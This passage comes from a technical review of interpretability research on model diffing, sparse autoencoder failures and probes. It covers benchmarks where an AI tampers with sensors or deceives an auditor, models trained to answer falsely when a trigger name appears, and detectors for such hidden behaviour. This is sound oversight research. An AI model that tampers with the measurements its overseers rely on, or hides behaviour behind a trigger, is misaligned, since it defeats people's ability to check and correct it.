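The two activations can have different numbers of coordinates, so the networks don't need the same design. To find features that belong to only one network, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

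R = |dᵢᴬ| / (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|).

A feature with lengths 0.5 and 0.5 has R = 0.5 and is shared. One with lengths 0.9 and 0.1 has R = 0.9, so it contributes mostly to A. Researchers call a feature exclusive to A if R is close to 1, and exclusive to B if R is close to 0.

Ordinary training discourages features exclusive to one model, because only a limited number of features can be active at once. A feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more than a feature that helps with only one.

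In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) countered this by dividing the dictionary in advance into features for A, features for B and shared features. A feature reserved for A has no direction in B, so it doesn't have to be useful for both models. They applied the method to two pairs of language models with different architectures: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B.

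Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the feature, the model produced text resembling propaganda, and when they pushed its activations the opposite way, the answer became more truthful. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had one for refusing requests on copyright grounds, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but they didn't know about the copyright one in advance.

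### How reliable the exclusive features are

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the crosscoder had aligned the two networks. They took three directions that make Llama sycophantic, evil or prone to inventing facts. To translate each direction to Qwen, they found the shared features closest to it and combined those features' directions in Qwen. Adding the translated sycophancy direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. None of the original directions closely matched a single feature in the dictionary, as the highest cosine similarity with any of the 131,072 features was 0.38.

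They also tested the method on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one network. The divided dictionary recovered more of these exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it usually produced more false alarms too. They consider this acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than examining a harmless one.

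Real networks don't come with a list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken used a substitute test. They trained a linear map from one network's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They translated each feature through this map, strengthened it in both networks, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The reserved groups had more features with the maximum score of 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's supposedly exclusive features scored 1.

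This is partly because the standard crosscoder's 500 features most biased toward Llama still contribute to both networks. Their average R was 0.888, and at that value the Llama direction is only about eight times as long as the Qwen direction.

Results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs with the divided dictionary, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features for particular Chinese political positions in two or three. Someone who trained only one crosscoder could easily miss a real difference. Most features in the reserved groups didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening, followed by further tests of the differences it finds.

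This method has two limitations when applied to behaviorally identical classifiers. First, an exclusive feature shows that the two networks represent something differently, but not that either classifier's answer depends on it. To test for that dependence, an investigator would have to measure the feature's indirect effect, as SHIFT does. Second, the two classifiers may well be fine-tuned versions of the same language model, and in preliminary experiments Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their method can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. They found their clearest differences between models from different companies, which also behave differently.

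### Comparing what two models write

A much simpler approach is to give both models the same prompts and have a language model describe how the responses differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with an SAE-based method.

Their language-model method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two responses.
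2. A clustering algorithm groups similar differences from all the prompts.
3. Gemini summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".
4. The hypothesis goes to whichever model most of the differences in the group point to. If neither model accounts for at least 65% of them, the method discards the group.

The SAE method feeds the same prompts and responses to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which of that model's SAE features are active on each response. It selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of responses, and Gemini turns them into hypotheses. Neither method uses the activations of the models under comparison, so the result doesn't show how language models compare with crosscoders.

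Both methods generated hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts, and Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on another 500. For each pair of responses, a language model judge chose the one that showed the described behavior more strongly, or neither, without being told which model the hypothesis named. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge chose a response. Accuracy is the share of those choices that match the hypothesis, so guessing gives 50%.

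In one experiment they compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which tends to make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. These are some of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned version:

| Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Language model | gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
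| Language model | invents facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| SAE | gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice as an overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| SAE | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 91.1% | 9.0% |

Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected the difference in length, an average of 68 tokens against 496. The perfect accuracy in the first row is less impressive because it comes from only 17 pairs, 3.4% of the 500.

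Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods showed that the newer version uses more tables, and a direct count confirmed this, with the share of responses containing a table rising from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language-model method described the change as using tables to organize information, while the SAE method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text.

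This difference in style was consistent. On a scale from 1 (hypotheses about single tokens) to 5 (hypotheses about general behavior), the language-model method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across the three experiments, and the SAE method between 2.4 and 3.5. Kempf and colleagues judge the two methods comparable in accuracy. That is fair for the fine-tuned models, where both averaged above 87%, but on the two Gemini versions the SAE method averaged 72.3% and the language-model method 63.4%. A practitioner who wants to know about general behavior has little reason to prefer the SAE method, though it may be better at catching small differences in wording and format.

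### A hidden assumption about gender

The third experiment is closest to the biography problem. It used a version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model assumes a female user when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring out such an assumption. They sampled 200 responses to each of these from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference. A larger check with 513 especially suitable prompts gave the same result.

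The two models handled gender similarly on ordinary prompts, although they differed in other ways. Better prompts might reveal the assumption, but someone would have to suspect gender first to choose them. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption, though they didn't test one.

Comparing outputs can't show which of two classifiers is better when they give the same answer on every input. Suppose a method receives a list of inputs with the answers of C₁ and C₂, and must name the better classifier. Swapping the two classifiers leaves the list unchanged, so the method makes the same choice, which is right in one order and wrong in the other. Averaged over both orders, it does no better than a coin flip, no matter how capable the language model reading the list is.

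This argument covers only final answers. Two biography heads that both answer "nurse" may still give different probabilities, and one might become less confident when a biography contains few pronouns. Those differences might help an investigator who can see them, but the formal problem doesn't guarantee that they exist.

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) applied the same idea to small classifiers for tables of data, such as medical records. A language model receives a sample of inputs with both classifiers' answers and describes how the classifiers differ. A second language model then tests the description by using it to predict one classifier's answers from the other's. The classifier pairs disagreed on 15–30% of inputs. For decision trees that disagreed on 20–25%, the predictions were up to 80% accurate.

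That figure should be compared with a baseline. If two classifiers disagree on 20–25% of inputs, someone who copies the first classifier's answers is right about the second 75–80% of the time. Separate scores for agreements and disagreements are more informative. For logistic regression on data about blood donors, the best descriptions led to correct predictions on 64% of the disagreements and 83% of the agreements, whereas copying would score 0% and 100%. So the descriptions contain information about where the classifiers differ, even though overall accuracy barely reflects it. Adding a description of the decision trees' internal structure raised the best result to 90%, but this advantage depends on trees being easy to read.

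### Measurements that can be fooled

Nearly all the tests so far use signals that single words reveal. Marks proposed measurement tampering as a harder and more useful test. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a camera shows whether the diamond is there. The system could keep the diamond safe, or make the camera show a diamond after letting a thief take the real one. A classifier that predicts "the diamond is there" and one that predicts "the camera shows a diamond" agree as long as nobody tampers with the camera.

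Marks expects this to be a favorable case for interpretability because the bad classifier has to depend on information about the camera for every input, even when the camera is accurate, while the good one doesn't need that information. He argues that if interpretability tools are useful at all, they should be able to tell whether a classifier's output depends on information about the camera. He would like to see an interpretability method achieve the best score on an existing benchmark for this problem, and says that a failure would make him doubt the field's usefulness elsewhere.

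*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced that benchmark. Every example has several measurements and a true answer. In the trusted set, all the measurements match the true answer, so the set is ambiguous between the intended signal (the truth) and the unintended one (the measurements). The untrusted set includes examples where the measurements are wrong, and only the researchers know which ones.

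An example is a real positive if every measurement is positive and so is the truth. It is a fake positive if every measurement is positive but the truth is negative. The score is the AUC for telling real positives from fake ones, so guessing gives 0.5. There are four datasets:

| Dataset | True question | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault after this computer program runs? | the program overwrites the functions that report what is in the vault |
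| Stories | Will the AI in this story reach its profit target? | the AI deceives the auditor |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | edits made for other reasons have a similar effect |
| Function correctness | Is this program correct? | a wrong program passes every test |

In one diamond example, a thief removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness. Other code replaces the functions that report the vault's shine and contents with ones that always return the values for a diamond. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

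The untrusted set gives an investigator more information than the biography test does. It contains unlabelled inputs on which the two signals differ, so it belongs to the relaxed version of the formal problem. It also includes the measurement values. In the biography task, this would be like having biographies of female professors and male nurses labelled by gender but not by profession.

### Methods for detecting fake positives

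Roger and colleagues used two simple baselines. For the first, they fine-tuned a language model on the trusted set alone, hoping it would learn the truth. For the second, they fine-tuned it to predict the measurements on both sets, hoping it would be less confident about fake positives. Most of the more elaborate techniques freeze the second model and train a new probe on its activations.

One of these techniques looks for evidence of tampering. A failed attempt to tamper may fool one camera but not another, which leaves the measurements inconsistent. The technique trains a probe to separate these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. The probe could also detect successful tampering if it produces activations similar to those of failed attempts. Another technique, the dirtiness probe, separates trusted from untrusted positives, on the assumption that fake positives are more unusual than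 real ones.

A third technique uses concept erasure. It computes the average activation of the untrusted examples with all measurements positive, subtracts the average of the others, and removes the resulting direction from every activation. It then trains a probe on the trusted set. Erasure failed on the ambiguous biographies because it removed everything that separated the two groups, but a simplified example shows why it can work here.

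Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 if the measurements are positive and −1 if not, and the second does the same for the truth. In the diamond dataset, a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, so the positives average (1, 0.6). If the negatives are all at (−1, −1), the difference is (2, 1.6). Removing this direction leaves only the position along a line at right angles to it:

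| Example | Before erasure | Position after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted or real positive | (1, 1) | 0.16 |
| Trusted negative | (−1, −1) | −0.16 |
| Fake positive | (1, −1) | −1.41 |

The trusted positives and negatives are now closer together, but a probe can still separate them, and it places the fake positives firmly on the negative side. Without fakes, the difference would be (2, 2) and both trusted groups would end up at zero. With more fakes, the trusted groups stay further apart. This agrees with Roger and colleagues' results on the diamond dataset, where erasure beat the other probing techniques when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

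Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. Roger and colleagues say in one place that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that four do. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best, while a probe trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5 because it had learned something that is more common among the fakes. On text properties, the tampering probe and the dirtiness probe improved on the baselines but stayed far from the ceiling. On function correctness, nothing beat the simplest baselines.

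The last two datasets may be unfair tests, because failed tampering leaves no clear evidence in them. The models were also worse at predicting the measurements in these datasets, scoring 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.93 on diamonds and 0.91 on stories.

None of these techniques involves a person reading features, so they don't answer Marks's challenge. It is unclear whether anyone has since answered it with an SAE. Reading features might also be harder than he suggests. If a program overwrites the function that reports the diamond, that is a good reason to suspect the diamond is gone. A classifier that detects whether the diamond is really there could therefore depend on a feature for overwritten functions, and a person who flagged every feature about measurements would remove that feature.

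### Probes that follow the truth when the output is wrong

Another line of work trains models to be wrong on purpose and tests whether their activations still contain the right answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) fine-tunes eight language models on each of twelve datasets. The models learn to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the faulty rule is to accept an answer only if its first digit is one too high.

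Mallen and Belrose trained linear probes on Alice's questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and tested them on Bob's questions, the hardest quarter. This training set is also ambiguous, since a probe could learn either the true answer or the answer the model will give, which are the same on Alice's questions. The two answers often differ on Bob's questions.

The probes mostly followed the truth. These are AUC scores for the best method, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false answers as its weights:

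| Task | Probe on Bob's hard questions | Model's own output for Bob | Model's own output for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Addition | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Multiplication | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Modular addition | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Capital cities | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Average of eleven tasks | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The probe beat the model's output for Bob on eight of the eleven tasks, and recovered about three-fifths of the average difference between Bob's answers and Alice's. The gain was largest where Bob's rule is systematically wrong. On capital cities, the model's output was as accurate for Bob as for Alice, and considerably better than the probe.

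The choice of layer matters. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output instead. This is plausible, since a network has to work out what it will say before the end. Mallen and Belrose choose the earliest layer where

AUC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUC of any layer − 0.5).

If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule is to take the first layer that scores at least 0.88. This requires only data of the same kind as the training set, so someone could apply it without labels for Bob's questions. It might not help with the biographies, because gender is readable from the first layer onward.

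The result is encouraging for signals more complicated than words, because a probe trained where people can check the answers can remain useful where they can't and where the model's output is wrong. But fine-tuning added Bob's errors artificially to models that had already learned many of the right answers. A model that had learned human misconceptions from its original training text might store them differently.

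### Detecting that something has changed

Mallen and Belrose also tried to detect Bob's questions without knowing what the model was doing wrong. They recorded the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example was from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.94.

The score was partly an artifact of the names. Every normal example contained "Alice" and every faulty one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced each name with a set of sixteen and tested on names the detector had not seen. On every task except modular addition, detection was no better, and on many it was much worse.

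They then compared many kinds of detectors, including some based on SAE features. No detector worked for every model and task. One detector that could also use unlabelled test data averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. Tasks that were easy for one kind of detector were usually easy for the others, so a better choice of features may not be enough.

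As with gendered words, a single token had separated the two groups. The correction affects the detection scores more than it affects the earlier result about truth, because the truth probes had to predict answers, which they couldn't do from the name alone.

### Removing directions during training

SHIFT removes unwanted features after a classifier has learned to use them, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes them while a language model is being fine-tuned. A person first examines candidate directions from either an SAE or principal component analysis and picks out the unwanted ones. As the model trains, the method subtracts the part of each activation that lies along those directions, so the model has less opportunity to learn to use the unwanted concepts.

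Casademunt and colleagues report that, without changing the training data, this made harmful answers about ten times less frequent in models that fine-tuning would otherwise have made broadly harmful. The unwanted signal here is more abstract than a pronoun. The method resembles SHIFT with retraining, except that it trains the language model itself instead of only a small head. It also depends on a person recognizing the unwanted directions.

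### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks predicts that this recognition will fail in the case he considers most important. Suppose one classifier labels statements true or false using the best knowledge of a model that knows more than any person, and the other labels them by whether a smart human would believe them. The two agree on every statement that people can judge reliably, such as "Paris is the capital of France".

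Marks thinks it would mostly be possible to find the features that each classifier relies on, but he expects the next step, in which a person judges those features, to fail completely. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would both be active on statements that the person recognizes as true. They would differ only on statements where smart humans are wrong, and the person would probably be wrong about those too. The person therefore couldn't tell the two features apart from the statements they can check, which is the same problem they had with the classifiers.

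Marks sees the biography experiment as some evidence against the view that features are no easier to understand than the behavior of the whole network, but he accepts that this view seems exactly right for truth and belief. He hopes a feature's connections to other features will help tell the two apart, because a feature for belief might depend on information about people while a feature for truth might not.

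A commenter on his proposal gave an example of how this could help. If a classifier used a feature for how smart the asker is to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it, that would be a warning sign. A person could recognize such a feature without knowing the answers to difficult questions.

The reply works only if the classifier arrives at human beliefs by representing a particular person. A network might instead learn directly from its training text which claims people generally accept. It would then have no feature for the person asking, and the feature for accepted claims could look just like a feature for truth.

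## Why the sparse-feature pipeline can lose to simpler methods

Word deletion matched retrained SHIFT on the biographies, at least at a well-chosen layer, and SAE probes did no better on average than probes on raw activations across the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. Such results could have several causes, because SHIFT has several stages, from the dictionary to the ablation, and each can lose information that the next one needs, while a dense probe has only one.

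### Information in the error term

Marks and colleagues report that the SAE's features account for 88% of the variance at the layer that the biography head reads. When they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, Pythia's average next-token loss rose by 0.48, which means the geometric-mean probability of the correct token fell to about 62% of its former value.

The other 12% of the variance is in the error term ε, which SHIFT leaves in place. We can't infer from this percentage how much gender information ε contains. Suppose an activation has a total variance of 10, and its component along one direction is +0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, with almost no other variation. That direction contributes only 0.01 to the variance, or 0.1% of the total, yet a linear probe could read gender from it perfectly. An SAE could leave that direction out with almost no effect on its reconstruction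 score.

The best evidence that the error term matters for SHIFT is still its poor result with the cut general dictionaries of Muhamed and colleagues.

Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction would remove ε, along with any information about profession that ε contains. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this kind of experiment measures the effects of the feature edit and the reconstruction damage together. An engineer therefore has to choose between leaving some of the unwanted signal in place and damaging the rest of the activation.

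An error term has an indirect effect, just as a feature does, so we can measure how much a classifier relies on it. Marks and colleagues noticed that error terms accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in SAEs that seemed better, and they suggest using this share to measure SAE quality.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

An SAE can also capture a concept but put it in the wrong features, or in too many of them.

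Splitting replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. SHIFT keeps features whose average effect is above 0.1. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for female pronouns, with an effect of 0.3, and a larger SAE has four features for the same pronouns in different contexts, each with an effect of 0.075. None of the four passes the threshold, so no one inspects them.

*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a standard way to count splits, using the task of detecting a word's first letter. Both the procedure and this use of the task come from *A is for Absorption* (2024). Detection is scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected). A letter counts as split if adding a second feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. Using a smaller dictionary isn't a reliable remedy. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*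 (2025) tested one-feature probes on eight datasets with GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, and the effect of size varied by dataset.

Absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on American cities except New York and Detroit, because each has its own feature. The Detroit feature then includes the directions for both "American city" and Detroit. The sparsity penalty favors this because one combined feature has a lower total activation than two separate ones.

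In biographies, the same could happen with a word such as "midwife". Nearly all midwives are women, so a "midwife" feature might include the direction for "woman" while the general feature for women stays inactive on that word. A reviewer would probably keep the "midwife" feature as relevant to nursing, so ablating the general feature would leave this gender information in place. The example is hypothetical, but *A is for Absorption* found the same pattern with first letters. In a case study, the feature for a letter was inactive on a word that began with it, and another feature carried the information and influenced the model's output. None of the public Gemma SAEs in that study detected first letters as well as a logistic regression probe did.

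Hedging is the mixing of two correlated concepts in one feature, because the SAE has room for only one of them. Suppose an SAE has a feature for "woman" but none for "nursing". Training minimizes the squared error, so the best reconstruction for each group is that group's average. When the feature is inactive, the SAE outputs the average activation for men, and when it is active, the average for women. The feature's direction is the difference between the two:

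(woman direction) + h × (nursing direction), where h = P(nursing | woman) − P(nursing | man).

If the two concepts are independent, h is zero and the feature represents only one of them. If nursing comes up in 6% of texts about women and 1% of texts about men, h is 0.05. In the ambiguous set, every woman is a nurse and no man is, so h is 1 and the feature represents both concepts equally.

This derivation assumes that the feature is equally strong for every woman, but the direction of its result matches small simulations by Chanin and colleagues. In those simulations, a single-feature SAE learned one of two concepts correctly when the concepts were independent. When they were correlated, it mixed in some of the other concept unless the sparsity penalty was high. When they were anti-correlated, it mixed in a negative amount of the other concept regardless of the penalty.

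The next table shows the effect on repair. The first coordinate stands for "woman" and the second for "nursing". The ablation subtracts (1, h) from every woman's activation.

| Biography | Before ablation | After, h = 0.2 | After, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| male professor | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| female professor | (1, 0) | (0, −0.2) | (0, −1) |
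| male nurse | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With h = 0.2, women now look slightly less like nurses than men in the same profession do, but a retrained head can still classify all four groups correctly. With h = 1, the two training groups become identical, so retraining can't separate them. Concept erasure failed on the ambiguous set in the same way. Hedging therefore does the most harm when the intended and unintended signals are strongly correlated in the SAE's training text.

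Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old directions had moved along the new ones. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell steeply as SAE size increased but didn't reach zero even at 65,536 features. Widening the SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. The Matryoshka design reduces absorption but has more hedging, because its inner levels are in effect narrow SAEs.

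Gender and nursing are both common topics on the web, so Pythia's SAEs, with 32,768 features each, probably have features for both. In the simulations, an SAE with room for both concepts learned them correctly despite the correlation. So hedging probably doesn't explain much of SHIFT's remaining error on the biographies. Hedging is a bigger worry for rare concepts, which are more likely to lack their own features.

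### Tests with known features

Artificial data with known concepts can show directly whether an SAE has missed or mixed them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the same kind of data as Chanin's audit, with 16,384 concepts, some of them correlated, in 768 coordinates. Its SAEs again have only 4,096 features, because the researchers expect any real SAE to have fewer features than its model has concepts.

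Each SAE feature was then treated as a detector for the true concept closest to it. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the same kind of activations reached 0.974. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.88 means that a feature misses about 120 of every 1,000 occurrences of its concept and gives about 120 false alarms, compared with 26 of each for a probe.

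The comparison favors the probes, since they receive labels for every concept and the SAEs receive none. The two averages also cover different concepts. The probes' average is for the 4,096 most frequent ones, while the SAEs' is for whichever concepts their features match best. Still, the SAEs fall short even though every concept in this test is a direction by construction, so a common explanation of SAE failures, that language models may not represent concepts as directions at all, does not apply here.

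Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the correlations. Stronger correlations raised the share of variance that the SAEs explained but slightly lowered their F1, as we would expect if SAEs exploit correlations by mixing concepts. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have concluded that stronger correlations helped. Matching Pursuit, the design with the best reconstruction, had poor F1.

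Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report a larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. They packed 3,200 independent concepts into 100 coordinates and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features. When some concepts were much more frequent than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the concepts and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent. This artificial model is far more crowded than the one in *SynthSAEBench*, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to language models. For biographies, the bias toward frequent concepts suggests that an SAE would represent "she" well but might have no feature for an uncommon first name.

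### Choosing features by their effect

On the ambiguous set, a feature that mixes gender and profession has the same effect whichever signal the classifier uses. It may even rank above a clean feature, because both of its parts help. The person reading it then has no good option, since keeping it keeps some gender information and ablating it removes some profession information.

A sceptic can also ask why choosing features by their performance on a dataset should work better than training a probe on the same dataset. Both methods use the same labels, but the probe optimizes the target directly and can use any direction in the activation space, while feature selection is limited to the directions the SAE learned. If the selected features generalize better, the extra information must come from something other than the labels.

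The SAE's training text is one possible source of information beyond the labels. It might make SAE features a better starting point for classifiers than arbitrary directions, but the results on the 113 datasets suggest that this advantage is small or absent. Another source is the person's judgement. In the biography experiment, the judges gave 67 yes-or-no answers about which features were relevant, information that the ambiguous labels don't contain. The sceptic's argument is therefore strong against sparse probing and weaker against SHIFT.

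The argument for using an SAE is that a probe alone can't identify a signal nobody has labelled. The weights of a probe trained on the ambiguous set don't show whether it relies on gender or profession. But there are ways to investigate this without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the tokens where a dense probe scored highest and found that it relied on punctuation. An investigator could also train several probes on the ambiguous set, penalize them for pointing in similar directions, and inspect each one the same way. The resulting directions might be harder to interpret than SAE features, and comparing the two would test whether the SAE is worth using.

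Examining the classifier's internals can also reveal clues that a probe misses. Suppose a classifier outputs "nurse" when any of three clues is present, and one clue appears in the training data only together with the other two. A probe trained to predict the classifier's outputs can leave out that clue without losing accuracy on this data. Tracing the connections into the output could reveal it. SHIFT's ranking, like the probe, would probably miss it, because ablating the clue doesn't change the output when the other two are present.

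### Reading a feature from its strongest examples

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. These passages can't show where the feature fails to activate, so they hide absorption. A reviewer who saw a list of American cities would have no reason to notice that Detroit was missing.

A feature's strongest examples can also suggest the wrong description. When Marks and colleagues had researchers label features, a common mistake was to describe the subject matter and overlook the grammar. A feature for plural nouns might be labeled "text about politics" if its strongest examples came from political articles.

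Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weak evidence if it is based only on selected examples. A better test is whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text, especially on easily confused cases. For a feature labelled "nursing", the most informative cases would be passages about male nurses and about women in other jobs. General text contains such passages, so this check would be allowed even in the hard version of Marks's problem, but someone would have to think of gender as the alternative explanation.

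Even an accurate description doesn't guarantee that a feature is useful for changing a model's behavior. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe features and then use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each feature. They measured usefulness by strengthening features while the model was writing and having a judge score whether the intended concept appeared, whether the model still followed its instructions, and whether the text was fluent.

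Kendall's tau between the SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by usefulness was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is 1 if every pair of SAEs is in the same order in both rankings, 0 if half the pairs are, and −1 if none are. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also the more useful one about 65% of the time.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. Tau was 0.54 with about 50 features active per token and −0.22 with about 520, though the latter isn't clearly different from zero. Wang and colleagues then restricted the usefulness test to features that strongly change the model's confidence in its next token. Selecting features this way improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection rule, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

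This is only indirect evidence about SHIFT, because Wang and colleagues strengthened features to influence what a model writes, while SHIFT zeroes them to change what a classifier uses. They also compared whole SAEs, so their result doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE are more useful. Kulkarni and colleagues compared individual features in image models and found almost no connection between interpretability and steerability. In the biography classifier, by contrast, the features with the largest effects were rated much more interpretable than random ones. With SHIFT, it is therefore safer to measure a feature's effect and interpretability separately than to infer one from the other.

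### What an ablation removes

Ablating a feature subtracts everything along its direction, including any part of the intended signal that lies along it. Retraining the head made up much of SHIFT's initial shortfall on Pythia, but it can't restore information that the ablation deleted. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from correcting the head's offset and how much from changing its weights. Refitting only the offset would separate the two effects.

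Ablation can also mislead about what the classifier used. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which activations are copied between inputs, and a similar problem can arise with ablation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for women and 0 for men, but the classifier does not use it. The second is always 0 in ordinary biographies, but changing it would affect the classifier's output. A feature along (0.71, 0.71) has strength 0.71 for a woman, and zeroing it changes her activation from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The change in the second coordinate may change the classifier's answer, even though the classifier never used gender.

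Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several controls for such cases, including making a random edit of the same size and replacing a feature's strength with a naturally occurring value instead of zero.

### Random dictionaries as a control

If a pipeline works because of its SAE's learned features, replacing them with random ones should make it fail. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on standard benchmarks with three restricted kinds of SAE. The first has random directions that stay fixed during training. In the second, each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at or above 0.8. In the third, each feature responds to a fixed pattern in the activation, and training changes only how strong that pattern must be to trigger the feature and which direction the feature adds.

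These are their scores at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the BatchTopK design. The one- and five-feature probes are sparse probes, for which guessing gives 0.5. The causal editing score is RAVEL's disentanglement score.

| SAE | Variance explained | One-feature probe | Five-feature probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
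| Directions near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random response patterns | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They pick the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two models, two designs and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probes and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

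The baselines are also only partly random. In the first two, the SAE still learns when each feature should be active, and sparse probes and interpretability ratings depend only on when features are active. The fixed directions in the table also come from a distribution fitted to real activations. In the second baseline, a similarity of 0.8 allows a learned component of length 0.6, so a direction could have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true concept. That is very high in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

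The third baseline is the fairest control for what a feature responds to, and it did noticeably worse. About 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Its one-feature probes still achieved well over half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the dictionary's size, because with 73,728 features some will match any concept by chance.

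Benchmark scores should be reported alongside the score of a random dictionary of the same size. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. The random control would be especially informative for SHIFT, which depends on both when features are active and the directions they point in. In Chanin's audit, shuffling the directions reduced the SCR score to about zero, so SHIFT would probably also score poorly with shuffled directions, as a working method should.

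### An experiment to separate the causes

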